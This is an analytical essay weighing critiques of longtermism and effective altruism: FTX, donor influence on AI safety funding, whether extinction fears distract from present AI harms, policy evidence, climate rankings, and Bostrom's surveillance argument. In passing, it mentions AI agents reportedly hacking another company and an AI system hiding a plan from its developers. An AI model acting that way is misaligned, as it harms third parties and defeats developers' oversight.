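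FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, opened in February 2022 with MacAskill as an adviser. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* reports that it committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill also advised. About $7 million more went to fellowships, prizes and similar projects at these and other organisations connected with him. Even if every grant was a good one, the fund was supporting organisations connected with one of its own advisers.

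In November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them because about $8 billion of their money had gone to Alameda. MacAskill and the fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The news site Semafor reported that members of the effective altruism movement had debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018. Several early managers at his trading company, Alameda, quit that year, and Time later reported that they had warned leading effective altruists, including MacAskill, that he was dishonest and reckless. Alameda was still small and FTX did not yet exist, so their warnings could not have revealed the later theft. But the people who heard them had good reason to investigate Bankman-Fried before lending him their reputation.

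A recent essay in The New Republic calls longtermism a short step from a "moral permission structure" that celebrates wealth, and says that Bankman-Fried admitted as much in messages to a journalist after FTX collapsed. In them he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He later said he had meant the gestures companies make to please regulators, not his concern about malaria or pandemics. Neither statement is strong evidence of what he believed. If he was a hypocrite, FTX shows that effective altruism can give a dishonest businessman a good name, which supports the critics' claim about moral licence, but it shows little about people who sincerely believe the doctrine.

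If Bankman-Fried was sincere, the case is more troubling for the philosophy. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. He said, with some qualifications, that he would play and keep playing double or nothing. Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent (0.51 × 2 = 1.02). After ten rounds the expected value is 22 percent higher, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about 1 in 840.

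A second billion would add little to a trader's own happiness but might save nearly as many lives as the first, so traders who earn money to save lives have much less reason to stop early than those who earn it for themselves. Effective altruism can therefore remove an ordinary restraint on financial risk. This does not make theft acceptable under the philosophy. Greaves and MacAskill's side constraints would forbid it, and a fraud that destroys a movement's reputation is a poor bet by almost any calculation. Such frauds also occur without a philosophical motive, as in the larger one run by Bernard Madoff.

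Crary objects that longtermists never ask whether lawful fortunes are just. Her objection would stand even if Bankman-Fried had been honest, and she calls his fraud "a sideshow to the main event". This approach is sounder than judging a doctrine with thousands of adherents by one criminal.

### Three ways money could shape ideas

The donors' records show that money and longtermist ideas grew together, but not which caused the other. Donors may fund researchers whose ideas already suit them, which might explain how sincere believers come to dominate a field. Researchers may adjust their conclusions to please donors. Or good arguments may persuade donors to spend money against their own interests.

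Each explanation predicts something different. If donors choose ideas they already favor, well-argued ideas they dislike should be underfunded. If researchers adjust their views to suit donors, their conclusions should change with their funding, and those with permanent university posts should disagree with donors more often than those on short contracts. If arguments persuade donors, donors should change what they fund after hearing them and be willing to give something up to do so. No systematic study appears to have tested these predictions, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

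There is good evidence that donors select which subjects get studied. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects, including the welfare of wild animals and the possible sentience of AI systems, although the arguments for studying them had not become weaker. Moskovitz cited the limits on his time and energy and the burden of defending unusual grants in public. This shows that which research continues can depend on a donor's comfort, but not that Moskovitz wanted to protect his wealth.

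Funders can shape a field by choosing whom to support, without changing anyone's mind. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people. MATS reports that over 80 percent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security, some at the largest AI companies and in government institutes. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) presents this as proof that early grants to small projects can succeed. A critic could use the same numbers to show how a modest grant can turn one set of concerns into a profession.

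The critics also need to show that donors choose to fund what serves their interests, and the evidence for this is mixed. Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook, have spent heavily on better conditions for hens, which does nothing to increase their wealth. Their AI funding is harder to judge because they paid for research on the dangers of AI and were also early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved that stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, according to a spokesperson quoted in KSL. They may still want Anthropic to do well, since a higher share price could give the nonprofit more to spend.

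The order of events gives some support to the view that the funders were persuaded. Moskovitz and Tuna started looking for the best causes before they settled on AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, writes that he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought, and that several years of rapid progress in AI changed his mind. He was defending his own organisation's spending when he wrote this, but AI did improve as quickly as he says.

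Grants that hurt AI companies would be better evidence. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. The attention must have been unwelcome at OpenAI, but OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. A harder test will come when Anthropic's employees can give away their shares. If many of them pay for campaigns to make every company stop, including their own, self-interest will look like a poor explanation for what gets funded. The critics' suspicion will be harder to dismiss if the employees fund only research that helps companies release products more safely.

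Thiel's change of heart fits well with the idea that funders select researchers whose views they like. He supported Yudkowsky's institute when it seemed to promise a technological transformation, and turned on Yudkowsky once Yudkowsky wanted AI research to stop. The episode also counts against the idea that researchers simply adjust their views to suit funders, since Yudkowsky moved further from what Thiel wanted to hear.

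### Pressure on critics

If researchers adjusted their work by censoring themselves, the change would be easy to miss, so reports of pressure are important. Torres's colleagues withdrew from joint projects, and Simon Jenkins received a phone call after criticising the movement online. These experiences concern personal and professional ties more than grants, but Cremer and Kemp's account connects the pressure to money.

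When Cremer and Kemp circulated a draft of their 2021 paper on existential-risk studies, some colleagues tried to stop them from publishing it. Senior scholars told them privately that criticising central figures could make it impossible to get funding from effective altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. Their account is evidence that researchers were afraid of donors, not that any donor had threatened them, though such fear can silence people even if it is mistaken.

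Other effective altruists evidently shared the fear. In January 2023 a group of them published a long critique of the movement anonymously because they worried about their careers. But in 2022 the movement had held a contest for criticism of itself, with $100,000 in prizes. That was more than most movements do, although the movement also chose the judges.

Relying on one main funder makes such fears reasonable. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says that global health should depend less on any single funder, including Coefficient, partly to reduce "the risk of groupthink". It also says that global health already has more large funders than many of Coefficient's other fields, so the danger must be greater in AI safety. To work faster, Coefficient now requires only one person besides the grant's investigator to actively approve a typical AI or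 biosecurity grant. A researcher who offends either of them may have few other funders to apply to.

### The critics' patrons

Defenders of longtermism reply that critics exaggerate the importance of some famous gifts. The $1.5 million of Musk's money that reached Bostrom's institute was trivial to Musk and hardly proves that he was devoted to its ideas. But a gift that is small for a billionaire can be large for its recipient. Thiel's roughly $1 million paid for much of the work of Yudkowsky's institute, which then had only a few employees. The reply therefore answers claims about what Musk and Thiel believe better than it answers claims about what their money made possible.

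Another reply is that most research and activism has had rich patrons. Arthur and Lewis Tappan, who were silk merchants, helped finance the American campaign against slavery in the 1830s, and few people think less of abolition because of it.

Critics of longtermism also have rich patrons. Gebru's institute, DAIR, opened in 2021 with $3.7 million from several donors, including the Ford and MacArthur foundations and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The money behind these three foundations came from cars, insurance and currency speculation. Crary praises recent criticism of the Gates Foundation and other very large charities, which revives a twentieth-century debate about the political harm done by the Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations. If a rich patron were enough to discredit an idea, Gebru's criticism of the AI industry would be discredited along with longtermism.

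DAIR's funding differs from AI safety's in two relevant ways. First, DAIR's conclusions do not obviously benefit car companies, whereas some of the people now preparing to fund AI safety own shares in AI companies. Second, DAIR started with about 1 percent of what Coefficient committed to AI safety and security in 2025. A critic of the AI industry who loses the Ford Foundation's support can apply to several other large foundations with similar interests, while an AI safety researcher who loses Coefficient's support has far fewer alternatives.

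## Whether fear of extinction diverts concern from present harms

Gebru and many other critics think talk of human extinction diverts public attention, money and political will from the harms that AI and the companies building it cause now. AI safety research has far more money than Gebru's institute, but its funding may not have reduced anyone else's.

These kinds of diversion can occur separately. Voters might worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while their parliament devotes its only debate on AI to superintelligence. In each case, the critics need to show that present harms would have received more concern if people had talked less about extinction. Pointing out that time and money are limited doesn't show this, because an hour spent on extinction may replace an hour spent on something unrelated to AI.

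### Gebru's examples and Hinton's comparison

At her 2023 event with Torres, Gebru argued that longtermism lets billionaires treat the people they exploit as a small concern. Her example was Tesla, whose treatment of its factory workers had led to what she called the biggest racial discrimination case in California's history. She imagined someone reassuring Musk that he was too important to worry about the case and should be saving humanity instead.

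Her other examples involve AI itself. In the transcript that Truthdig published, she describes Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs. One of them said that five months of the work had left him in a mental state that made him lose his family. She also mentions people falsely accused of crimes because face recognition software misidentified them, and students falsely accused of cheating because a program labelled their essays machine-written.

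These harms are serious, but the examples show only that the harms happened while people were talking about extinction. Social media companies were already using Kenyan contractors to sift disturbing material before ChatGPT existed, and employers have long ignored complaints of racism without any theory of the far future. Gebru gave no evidence that Musk would have treated his workers better if he had worried less about AI.

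Her evidence about Geoffrey Hinton is more direct. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI might take control from people. On CNN (2023), Jake Tapper asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were rather different from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Gebru later recalled him calling her concerns "minuscule", a word he did not use in that interview. But he did rank her concerns below his own when asked about supporting her, and critics object to this use of the ranking.

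Margaret Mitchell, whom Google forced out soon after Gebru, complained that Hinton was "skipping over" harms to marginalised people to worry about something farther off, as Fortune (2023) reported. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee, said in an interview with Fast Company Middle East that the people who had raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI were mostly women, particularly Black women and women of colour, and that they had been easy to ignore until a famous man spoke. Her complaint is about whom people listen to, so it would stand even if everybody worried about both kinds of danger.

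### Whether people worry less about present harms

The best evidence about public attention comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

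Participants in three groups read five headlines with short summaries. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, or how great their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should give these harms lower ratings.

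| What people rated about immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
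| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses. Only the lower rating for impact in Study 2 fits the distraction hypothesis. Its *p*-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce the result. The extinction headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

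The article's title is a little stronger than its results justify, since failing to find a consistent effect does not prove that there is none. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the result by citing the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

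These results call for caution, partly because the reported ratings did not force participants to choose between risks. A person can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a newspaper can't put both at the top of its front page. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show the effect of reading such headlines for years. Most importantly, they can't show how a foundation divides its budget, or which of two bills a government introduces when it has time for only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as if it were human, likewise accepts that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

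Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that extinction has not taken over public debate. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage concentrates on tangible social harms, including misuse, misinformation and damage to jobs and the environment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to involve the public in AI policy, report that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, campaigners who want a popular movement against the AI companies have a practical reason to talk about the harms that concern Gebru.

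### Two fields that rarely meet

The argument over research and money is mostly between two fields. AI ethics studies harms such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. AI safety tries to stop AI systems from behaving in dangerous ways that nobody intended, including ways that might cause a catastrophe.

Research on AI safety and research on AI ethics are largely separate. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) classified 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 as purely about safety (2,874), purely about ethics (2,959) or mixed (609). They found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same category. That figure overstates the separation, however, because about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields.

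In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how often AI ethics and AI safety researchers discuss each other's field. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers and checked the unusual cases themselves. In 95.4 percent of the papers, researchers did not seriously engage with the other field. They set out to discredit it in only 32 papers, and ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to write one. The dispute is therefore much more prominent in the press and on social media than in the research.

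A lack of contact between safety and ethics researchers doesn't show that safety is drawing people or money away from ethics. To show that, a study would need to find researchers who left ethics for safety, or ethics projects that lost their funding to safety projects. Neither study tried to do this. The similar numbers of papers give no sign that safety has driven out ethics, though two of the conferences specialise in ethics, which may have raised its count.

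*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found that many AI safety studies address immediate concerns, such as making current systems harder to trick and easier to understand. But *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that some researchers and organisations define the field by the dangers of AGI, and so marginalise bias, privacy and misinformation. A company could then boast about its safety spending while doing little about these harms.

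### Where the money would have gone

Grant figures are patchy, but those available do not show a fall in funding for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, a few months after Hinton's warnings, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, a higher annual rate. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on democracy, workers and the public.

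These grants are evidence against the claim that donors abandoned AI ethics. They do not show that fear of extinction helped the field, because ChatGPT had made donors more interested in every aspect of AI. Without the extinction debate, the grants might have been even larger.

The effect on present harms also depends on what AI safety's donors would otherwise have funded. If Moskovitz and Tuna had not been concerned about existential risk, they might have spent more on mosquito nets and better conditions for hens, which they already fund. If so, the people who lost out are more likely to be children in malarial countries than researchers at DAIR.

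The critics have a better case about companies. A company that finds research on its present conduct embarrassing can now pay for research on future machines, which lets it appear responsible without saying anything about its data workers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report this as one of the ethics researchers' main grievances. Confirming it would require comparing companies' budgets for the two kinds of work over time, and companies rarely publish them. Google did not need this excuse when it forced out Gebru and Mitchell, because extinction was not yet a fashionable subject.

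### What governments have done

If politicians were preoccupied with extinction, it should show in what they study and regulate. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed the 18 reports that AI committees in American states had published. Of these, 61 percent discussed discrimination and toxic content, and 44 percent discussed misinformation. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes, although 48 percent of the research documents used for comparison did. The committees consistently wrote more about AI's benefits than about its risks, and 11 of them said they wanted to promote economic growth. If they were distracted from present harms, the cause was probably the prospect of new jobs and investment.

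State laws show a similar pattern. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the policy-tracking service MultiState, counts 144 AI laws enacted in 2025. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, and only two, in California and New York, were broad safety laws for the most advanced AI models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts another 109 laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots. At that point, Illinois was the only state close to adopting a new safety law for the most advanced models.

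Brennen also reports that broad protection against discrimination by algorithms nearly collapsed in 2026, and that Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed two years earlier. This is a defeat for people who worry about present harms, but fear of extinction probably did not cause it. The Trump administration also opposed state safety laws for advanced models, and set up a task force to challenge any state AI law it considered too burdensome.

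The critics can point to better evidence in international diplomacy. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The government said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that criticises a leading argument for AI extinction risk, cites the summit as a sign of unprecedented political concern. It also cites SB 1047, a California bill aimed largely at existential risk. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and around the same time signed more than a dozen other bills on subjects such as deepfakes.

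A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article adds that focusing on immediate harms doesn't guarantee attention to people in poor countries, because rich countries also decide which of those harms count.

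The critics also have difficulty establishing cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Investment also doesn't have to distract anyone from present harms, since more people have reason to complain about a product when more people use it.

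### Rivals with some of the same remedies

In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Although the pause would have restrained companies they criticise, Gebru and her colleagues replied that the letter ignored harms already happening. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and stop exploiting workers. The two groups did compete in this case, because both were using the same few weeks of press interest to tell governments what to do first.

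The two camps still agree on a great deal. Bristow and colleagues observe that both distrust technology companies' promises, want strong regulation and fear that flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later. Many experts don't fit either camp. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation.

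Some technical remedies also serve both purposes. A method for seeing how an AI system reaches its decisions might reveal that it gives lower scores to loan applicants from certain neighbourhoods, or that it is hiding a plan from its developers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on understanding how AI systems reach decisions, as well as on unreliable tests, secrecy about training data and weak governance. The two groups also sometimes face the same opponent. A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which Republicans proposed in 2025 and Congress rejected, would have blocked laws against deepfakes as well as laws about catastrophic risk.

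Shared remedies work only if the rules cover both kinds of harm. The California and New York laws require developers to assess critical risks and report critical safety incidents. Neither a Kenyan worker's breakdown nor a hiring program that rejects older women would count as a critical safety incident. Inspectors required to look for dangerous weapons knowledge may never check who labelled the data.

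Longtermists can offer another reason to care about present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI does to society now may make other existential risks worse. For example, a country full of disinformation might handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. This gives longtermists a good reason to oppose disinformation but little reason to care about the Kenyan worker, whose suffering is very unlikely to affect humanity's survival. The critics want people to care about him for his own sake.

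### Climate change

The diversion claim is easier to examine for climate change because longtermists openly rank it below other dangers. Tallinn, the Skype engineer, told CNBC in 2020 that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". Ord estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that even fifteen degrees of warming would not pass the lethal limits for crops in most regions. Present policies are likely to lead to roughly three degrees by 2100.

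Torres opened the Current Affairs essay with Tallinn's remark and suggested that cynical readers might see a very rich man dismissing a threat that would mostly hurt other people. Critics have found MacAskill's sentence even worse. Heat that a crop survives can still ruin the harvest or kill farm workers. Nobody has observed agriculture in a world anything like that hot, so his confidence is hard to justify.

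Longtermists reply that the ranking is about extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a disaster can fall outside that category and still be one of the worst in history. The accusation that MacAskill thinks climate change doesn't matter is false. He wrote that extreme warming would do enormous harm to poor tropical countries that had done little to cause it, called this a colossal injustice, and praised the campaign for clean energy as proof that people can act for the long term.

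But strong longtermists give these ordinary harms very little weight when they set priorities. Suppose climate change will kill 50 million people this century if humanity survives it, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, that chance is equivalent to 100 billion deaths, 2,000 times as many. Almost all of a strong longtermist's concern about climate change would then come from the small chance of extinction.

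If only people alive today count, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from climate change is equivalent to 8 million deaths, and the ordinary deaths matter more. AI would still come first on Ord's figures, because a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to 800 million deaths. Someone who wants to put climate change above AI therefore has to dispute Ord's probabilities as well as the weight he gives to future people. Those probabilities are open to dispute. Kemp has argued that scientists have studied the most extreme climate scenarios far too little, so Ord's low estimate for climate change may partly reflect a lack of research. Ord also recognises that climate change could make other catastrophes, such as war between great powers, more likely, and his 1 in 1,000 excludes that indirect danger.

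Longtermists' other reason for ranking climate change lower is neglectedness, the idea that an extra dollar does more good where few people are already working. The world spends more than $1 trillion a year on climate change, thousands of times what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. Favoring the less funded problem is sound advice for a donor who cares equally about both, but the comparison depends on what the climate money is spent on. Most of it goes to power stations, electric cars and similar investments in richer countries, and very little helps a farmer in Malawi cope with drought.

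If other causes are more neglected than climate change, that can justify sending new donations to them without discouraging people who already work on the climate. Effective altruists have not always limited the argument to new donations. According to Cremer, the PELTIV scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested assigned a low value to people who worked on climate change.

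## Who decides for humanity

When longtermists rank climate change below AI, they are judging which losses humanity could recover from and which would ruin its future. A fairly small group of researchers and donors made that judgement, and it affects everyone. The democratic objection to longtermism is that this group, even if all its members were unselfish, has no right to decide for the rest of humanity what a good future is or which risks are worth taking to reach it.

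### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp (2021) set out the objection at length in *Democratising Risk*. They criticise one way of studying global catastrophes, which they call the techno-utopian approach and which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. They say individual writers fit the description to different degrees, much as countries can all be capitalist and still differ. An objection to the whole approach may therefore not apply to a particular longtermist, such as one who has no interest in posthumans.

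Their main complaint is that the field's definitions contain moral views that few people share. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counts humanity never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. As with the "crunch" in his 2002 paper, the outcome would count even if humanity survived and people lived peacefully and equally for a billion years. He could reply that some existential catastrophes are far worse than others. But he also wants preventing them to come before almost everything else, so his definition treats a future that many people would welcome as a danger to avert.

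Ord's definition does not specify what humanity's "potential" is. Cremer and Kemp think this can make matters worse, because readers may overlook, and so fail to challenge, values that a writer assumes without stating. They complain that Ord treats a permanent return to life without farming as the loss of humanity's potential without explaining why. An obvious explanation is that foragers could not deflect an asteroid or cure most diseases, but someone who cares more about freedom or equality than about how long humanity lasts need not accept it.

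These values can affect policy. Ord considers AI the greatest risk of the next hundred years, yet *The Precipice* recommends research into making advanced AI safe and does not recommend delaying it or putting it under democratic control. Cremer and Kemp noticed that researchers were more willing to call for a halt to dangerous work in biology than in AI, and suspected that this was because AI is central to the future those researchers hope for. The suspicion was more plausible in 2021 than it is now. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, and in October 2026 Forethought, a research group that MacAskill co-founded, argued that the United States could slow its most advanced AI work because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

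Cremer and Kemp propose separating questions that the field treats as one. Scientists can study what causes global catastrophes, and how likely they are to kill everyone, without first deciding whether extinction would be bad or what kind of society is best. Press coverage of Ord's best-known estimate, a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, shows why this separation is needed. Journalists often report the figure as the chance of extinction, but it also includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny.

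Cremer and Kemp also want the field to recruit researchers with different values and backgrounds, and to put its policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies and then a wider group of ordinary citizens. One of their reasons is that varied groups make better decisions. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in a mathematical model that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group whose members are individually better. But the model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer, so it is little help in deciding whether posthumans would be an improvement, though it does support using a more varied team to estimate the danger from volcanoes. Cremer and Kemp are more convincing when they argue that the people who will bear a risk should be able to refuse it.

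In *Democratising Risk*, a later version written for a book, Cremer and Kemp (2024) go further and say that the approach is aligned with the interests of elites who are adding to existential risk. This is much closer to the charge that longtermism is an ideology, and it needs separate evidence, because an unrepresentative group, such as an order of monks, may hold beliefs that are of no use to the rich.

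### Who effective altruists are

Effective altruists regularly survey their own movement. Of the roughly 2,000 people who took part in 2024, 68.8 percent were men and 26.3 percent were women, and the rest were non-binary or described their gender in another way. Three-quarters were white and about a tenth were Asian. The median age was 31. Among those who named a university, nearly 30 percent had attended one of the world's top 25. About 70 percent placed themselves on the political left and 4.5 percent on the right.

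The share of women was slightly lower than the 29.3 percent recorded in 2022, although people who joined recently are more likely to be women than those who joined in the early years. Nobody can check how well the respondents represent the movement, because its true membership is unknown, and the most committed members are probably the most likely to answer.

Most respondents are not rich. Earlier surveys found surprisingly low incomes, probably because so many effective altruists were students or had just started work. The great wealth belongs to the donors. The survey also covers effective altruists in general, not just longtermists. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half of respondents thought that every cause on the list, including climate change and mental health, should receive significant resources. Cremer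 and Kemp cite an older survey of transhumanists, conducted in 2007 among members of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men.

The concentration at famous universities is partly deliberate. Thorstad told New Humanist that the movement had spent money building research centres at Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Berkeley and elsewhere, and that longtermists had then gained "a lot of power and control" within it.

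None of this shows that longtermism is false, as Cremer and Kemp accept. But it matters who decides the questions that depend on judgment. Suppose a jury of twelve landlords hears a dispute over a tenant's deposit. If the case depends on adding up receipts, it hardly matters who the jurors are, because anyone can check the sum. If it depends on how much wear to a carpet is reasonable, the tenant has good grounds for wanting some tenants on the jury, even if these landlords are honest. Greaves and MacAskill's multiplication is like adding up the receipts, but deciding whether a future without advanced technology would be a tragedy is more like judging the wear to the carpet.

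Longtermists can answer that people with different values specialise in different causes, to everyone's benefit. Religious groups run many hospices, for instance, and few people complain that the staff are more devout than the public. This answer works better for people who study a subject or do voluntary work than for those who influence decisions that nobody can opt out of. Cremer and Kemp point out that Boris Johnson cited Ord while prime minister and that a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government.

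### What the public thinks about extinction

Most people agree with longtermists that preventing extinction matters. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a set of studies in the United States and China, found that people want governments to spend much more on preventing it. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent among American participants and 15 percent among Chinese participants. A field with more Chinese researchers might therefore be more worried about extinction.

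However, most participants ranked preventing extinction alongside healthcare, poverty and education, not above them. The median participant said extinction would have to be around 30 percent likely before preventing it became the highest priority. A strong longtermist who accepts the total view would make it the highest priority at a far lower risk. The public's position is close to MacAskill's weaker claim that the long-term future is *a* key priority, but people may hold it for different reasons.

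*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and leaves survivors to recover. Parfit had predicted this in 1984. Many people seem to fear extinction mostly because of the deaths it would involve. Yet more participants called extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. Opinions that change so much with the wording are a weak guide to policy, which helps explain why Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate as well as answer polls.

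### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Critics who fear that longtermists would override democracy often cite Bostrom's 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. It was luck that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

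His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and no world body can reliably solve the gravest problems between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade, so the argument does not depend on the value of the far future.

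Bostrom concludes that a general defence against black balls would require extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they come in, and officers investigate anything suspicious.

He qualifies this heavily. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that mass surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology could end political progress. He says the hypothesis gives us one reason to favour surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance"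 of the arguments, and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for workers in certain biology laboratories.

Critics tend to leave out these qualifications. Cremer and Kemp call surveillance and policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", though he does not say he prefers it. Torres comes closer to Bostrom's position in Current Affairs, writing that Bostrom wants to keep a global surveillance system and pre-emptive violence as options. The reference to violence comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, in which he argued that force might be needed to stop a country that insisted on developing a technology that could cause extinction. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that hostile readers often get Bostrom wrong, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of technology appears.

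In *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Bostrom said that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but it is not neutral either. He points out that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a new threat might give only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this may make oppression more likely, but says it "might be worth accepting that risk".

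Bostrom's own figures show how much injustice such a system might involve. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up innocent people in that proportion.

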